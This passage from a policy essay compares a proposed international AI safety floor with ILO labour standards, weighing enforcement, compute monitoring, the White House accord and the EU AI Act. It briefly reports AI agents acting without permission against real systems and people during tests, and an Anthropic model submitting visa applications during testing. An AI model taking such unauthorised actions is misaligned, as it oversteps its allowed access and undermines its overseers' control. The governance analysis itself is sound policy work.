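His evidence that restrictions drive activity out of sight is weaker. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that controls can be evaded, but not that the world would be safer without them. He also accepts that the benefits and dangers of open models are inseparable. He favours safeguards built into chips and an international body to oversee them, which would make poorer countries dependent on whoever controlled the chips.

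The argument about dependence is stronger. A ban on all open models would hurt latecomers badly, and it would look protectionist coming from a country whose companies sell access to closed ones. A floor that restricted only open models with proven dangerous abilities would leave most of the useful ones available. Latecomers would still want a guarantee that the restricted category would not grow whenever they got close to the frontier.

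### The five tests

The table applies the five tests for disguised protection to a floor with certified states and trade penalties.

| Test | A floor does well if | It does badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance removes the barrier | Any state that meets published rules gets a certificate | Members can add conditions later |
| Binds its authors | American and Chinese developers face the same tests as others | Powerful members never lose their certificates |
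| Who judges | An international body decides, with outsiders on its board | The founding states choose the judges |
| Penalty fits the breach | Members refuse the untested model | Members refuse cars and clothes designed with it |
| Help to comply | Poor states get money, training and time | They get only the text of the rules |

An AI floor could do better than the social clause on the second test. The United States asked others to accept labour conventions that it had not ratified, whereas a frontier rule would apply first to the countries with the most advanced developers. But the scheme Trager and colleagues propose leaves out military and intelligence systems, which is a large gap. A government without frontier AI might ask why its universities needed permission when the American and Chinese armed forces did not.

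The proposal offers to monitor companies on behalf of small states, which would help those states comply but would not give them the computing power that Bangladesh, DR Congo and many others want. DR Congo supports a proposed UN fund to build this capacity, and the floor's backers could show good faith cheaply by contributing to it.

Pakistan's warning exposes a weakness in the tests. They come from a dispute about goods that poor countries wanted to sell, so they cover only whether an exporter can get back into a market, but Pakistan wants to buy. A floor could pass all five tests and still leave a fully certified country unable to get advanced chips, because the countries that make them refused to supply it for other reasons. To meet Pakistan's objection, members would have to promise that a certified state could buy chips and models on the same terms as everyone else, which the United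 States would find hard to promise China.

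## Would an AI floor go unenforced?

An AI floor that every government considered fair could still fail because nobody enforced it. ILO standards are weak partly because states choose which conventions to ratify, report on their own conduct and face almost no penalty from the ILO for violations. Governments, employers and unions also dispute what the texts mean, and several of the largest countries have not ratified some of the main conventions. An AI floor would probably have all of these problems to some degree. A few AI companies would be much easier to police than millions of workplaces, but the United States and China would have to penalise their own leading companies. Powerful states have rarely done anything similar to enforce labour standards.

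### Would the ILO's weaknesses recur?

Joining an AI floor would be voluntary, as ratifying an ILO convention is, but this might matter less for AI, at least at first. A labour convention mostly protects workers in the countries that ratify it, so it needs many ratifications to do much good. An AI floor joined only by the United States and China would cover about nine-tenths of the world's AI supercomputing power, on Epoch AI's figures. Without those two, it would cover only about a tenth, even with a hundred members.

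The other countries have mostly avoided binding rules so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no law outside the EU required developers to test their models.

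Self-reporting would be a problem at two levels, because companies would report to national regulators, which would report to an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use in training. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find a training run that a developer did not report.

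Some partial checks exist. Cloud companies keep billing records, and large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods. Software that looks for such signs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to hide their training runs. A meter built into each chip would be harder to evade. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and the meters would take about four more years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the meters would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

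Labour inspectors also get help from the people at risk, which AI inspectors would mostly lack. A garment worker knows when the factory door is locked and can tell her union, and worker delegates bring most of the serious complaints at the ILO. Employees of an AI company may notice that it has skipped a test, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm work elsewhere and would not find out.

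Companies sometimes disclose failures. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute described AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These disclosures are encouraging, but a regulator can't learn anything from them about the companies that stay silent.

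Whether anyone could impose a penalty would depend on the agreement. Much like the ILO's Committee of Experts, almost every evaluation body in the 20 places that Schwab and colleagues studied has no power to act on its findings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let a network of government safety institutes pause a model's development, a far stronger power than the ILO has ever had. But if a company ignored an order to pause, only the government of the country where it operated could send police to enforce it.

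Disputes over what the rules mean would also recur and would do more damage. Employers and unions argued about the right to strike from 1989 until the court's opinion in 2026. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a two-year dispute about a safety rule could outlast the models it concerned.

A numerical threshold would leave less to argue about than a phrase like "freedom of association", but governments would first have to agree on one. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at between 10^21 and 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would also have to revise the threshold regularly as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Some researchers suggest revising it every couple of months, and each time governments would have to reconsider whom the rules cover.

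The absence of great powers would hurt an AI floor most. The ILO can help workers in Bangladesh even though the United States has ratified few of its conventions, but a frontier AI rule without the United States would miss most of the industry. When the White House announced its agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks no international agreement can bind an American government that sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. That may be too strong, since a serious accident or a new president could change the policy.

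*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese writing group, argues that export controls leave countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. If this is right, threatening to withhold chips, the most practical way to enforce a floor, also makes China less likely to join one.

### How would policing AI companies differ from policing factories?

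The biggest advantage an AI floor would have over labour standards is that it would cover far fewer companies. A regulator with 300 inspectors could post 20 at each of 15 frontier developers, but if it had to cover a million factories, each inspector would have more than 3,000 to visit. Even the American labour mechanism in Mexico, which can act against single factories, reaches few workers, while an AI regulator could plausibly reach every frontier developer.

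Cutting off a country's supply of chips is also a penalty that labour campaigners never had, because sweatshops don't depend on a rare foreign component. However, the country would keep the chips it had already bought, so the penalty would take effect slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that other countries may learn to make advanced chips before on-chip meters are ready.

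Late enforcement is a much bigger problem for AI than for labour. A union organiser dismissed by a factory still gains something if a panel orders her reinstatement two years later, but once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no ruling can recall the copies. An AI floor would therefore have to stop such a release in advance, whereas the ILO's procedures mostly respond to complaints about past events.

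A floor would also have to cover developers behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. So if a floor kept a dangerous ability out of the best American models but did not cover downloadable ones, the public might have that ability within a year anyway. The best downloadable models are Chinese, which is another reason a floor would need China's participation.

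#### What does a safety test prove?

Experts disagree about what an AI safety test shows, whereas anyone can see that a factory door is locked. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes in how testers word questions can change a model's score considerably. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

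A bad test result is also open to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it can't do a dangerous task in a test, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it can. For example, a model might answer hard questions about viruses without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help. Such a trial would be slow and hard to run safely.

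Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous before it can block a release, it will often lose, as the United States did when it had to prove that Guatemala's violations affected trade. The AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want to require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, which would make the rule much easier to enforce. But since nobody can yet prove that a model is safe, a strict version could block every release, and developers would call it a ban.

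#### Who would punish the strongest companies?

When the United States acts against a Mexican factory, most of the cost falls on Mexicans. To enforce an AI floor, it would have to delay or fine some of its own most valuable companies while their Chinese rivals kept working. The Chinese government would face the same choice with its own companies. Each government would have to trust that the other was enforcing the rules just as strictly, with no reliable way to check.

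Other states could be more willing to enforce a floor because they have less to lose at home, but they also have less power. The EU can fine an American developer or shut it out of the European market, though it can't stop the developer from training a model in Texas.

### What can anyone enforce in December 2026?

Several arrangements already cover parts of what a floor would require, but only the EU's has a legal penalty.

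| Arrangement | Who can impose a penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody, under the accord itself | None |
| US government review before release | Nobody | None, and the government cannot block a release |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | Nobody | None, because there are no published terms |
| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | The assessors, by publishing what they find | Bad publicity |
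| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding.

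The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

- **31 December 2026:** set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on models.
- **31 January 2027:** adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping to the accord.

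According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible aim, but the standards are internal, so the six companies could end up with six different minimums. Each company also hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. In Cambodia, by contrast, the ILO monitored the garment factories, and its findings affected how much the country could export.

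The government could still put pressure on a company that broke the accord, for example by asking Congress for a law or buying from the company's competitors. Its AI task force has already told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). But a company can't know in advance what it would lose by breaking the accord, and the government can overlook a breach by a company it likes.

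The government also reviews some models before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, it can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month, though Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release. In a September letter on the website of the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. A confidential review lacks even the publicity that the ILO mainly relies on to enforce its standards.

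#### US–China guardrails and outside assessors

After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" for AI were needed. Neither government has published any terms, so nobody could say what would count as a breach. The ILO's 1998 Declaration has no penalties either, but it lists the rights that states promised to respect.

Outside AI assessors have much better access than the ILO's experts. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

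These arrangements should make it harder for either company to hide a serious problem. But the assessors depend on the companies for access, and the only penalty they can impose is a critical report. Such a report could hurt a company seeking investors or large customers, but it would have little effect on one that didn't care about its reputation for safety, which would be unlikely to let assessors in anyway.

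#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to an enforceable floor. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the company more than the fine.

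These powers are too new to have much of a record. Leicht argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act. The Commission also has to consider American retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology rules. Fining a large American developer would be the first serious test of whether a government can enforce an AI standard against a foreign company whose own government objects.

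Few other governments could follow the EU's example soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and a government can't punish anyone for incidents it doesn't hear about. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed some confidential arrangements.

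### Do treaties work better with penalties?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and his co-authors published a systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

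The studies measured different outcomes, from child labour to migration. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures an effect's size relative to the uncertainty of the estimate. They then calculated average effects for six policy areas and for four design features: complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* finds that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency, which are the ILO's main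 tools and much of what the White House accord offers, made no detectable difference.

GATT membership was associated with less child labour, even though the GATT had no rule about it, while the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. The GATT result gives some support to the developing countries that recommended more trade as the remedy for poor labour standards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

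The review is evidence that an AI floor without penalties would achieve little, but it is weaker evidence that penalties would make one succeed. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. The timing of the effects also raises doubts, because studies found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, smaller ones when they ratified it and none when it came into force. A penalty normally can't apply until a treaty is in force, so the threat of one can explain these results only if governments change their behaviour in anticipation.

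Treaties from smaller negotiating groups also seemed to work better, though the evidence is only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think governments may weaken a text as they try to satisfy more countries. This favours starting an AI floor with a few major players, though that would not satisfy countries such as Barbados.

### Are aviation, shipping and money laundering better precedents?

Trager and colleagues modelled their plan on the international regimes for aviation, shipping and finance instead of the ILO. Each of these regimes has a penalty that labour standards lack. Regulators can ban a state's airlines, port inspectors can detain an unsafe foreign ship, and banks become wary of countries on the Financial Action Task Force's list.

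Aviation is the most encouraging of the three, partly because governments want safe aircraft for their own citizens and because crashes are public and hard to explain away. Still, a company's home state can be slow to act against it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The American regulator at first said it was still airworthy and grounded it only on 13 March, after most of the world had done so. Other countries could protect themselves by closing their airspace to the aircraft, but no similar measure would work nearly as well against a dangerous AI model that anyone could download.

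Shipowners can register their vessels in countries with lax oversight, much as AI developers might move to a state that has not adopted the floor. Port inspections limit the damage in shipping because a ship has to dock somewhere, but a model can reach its users without being inspected. Hoffman and his co-authors found that maritime treaties as a group had no measurable effect, though this might not be true of ship safety rules in particular.

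Anti-money-laundering rules are the clearest warning that compliance with a standard may not show whether it works. Compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's rules more than doubled in ten years, but that figure measures whether countries have the required laws and procedures. The Task Force assesses separately how well these work in practice, so the rise doesn't show that criminals launder less money.

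An AI floor could easily produce the same kind of success. Governments would pass laws and companies would write safety policies, because these are easy for an international body to count. The White House deadlines already encourage this, since all six companies could form a team, hire an auditor and hold a board meeting by the end of January 2027 without making any model safer.
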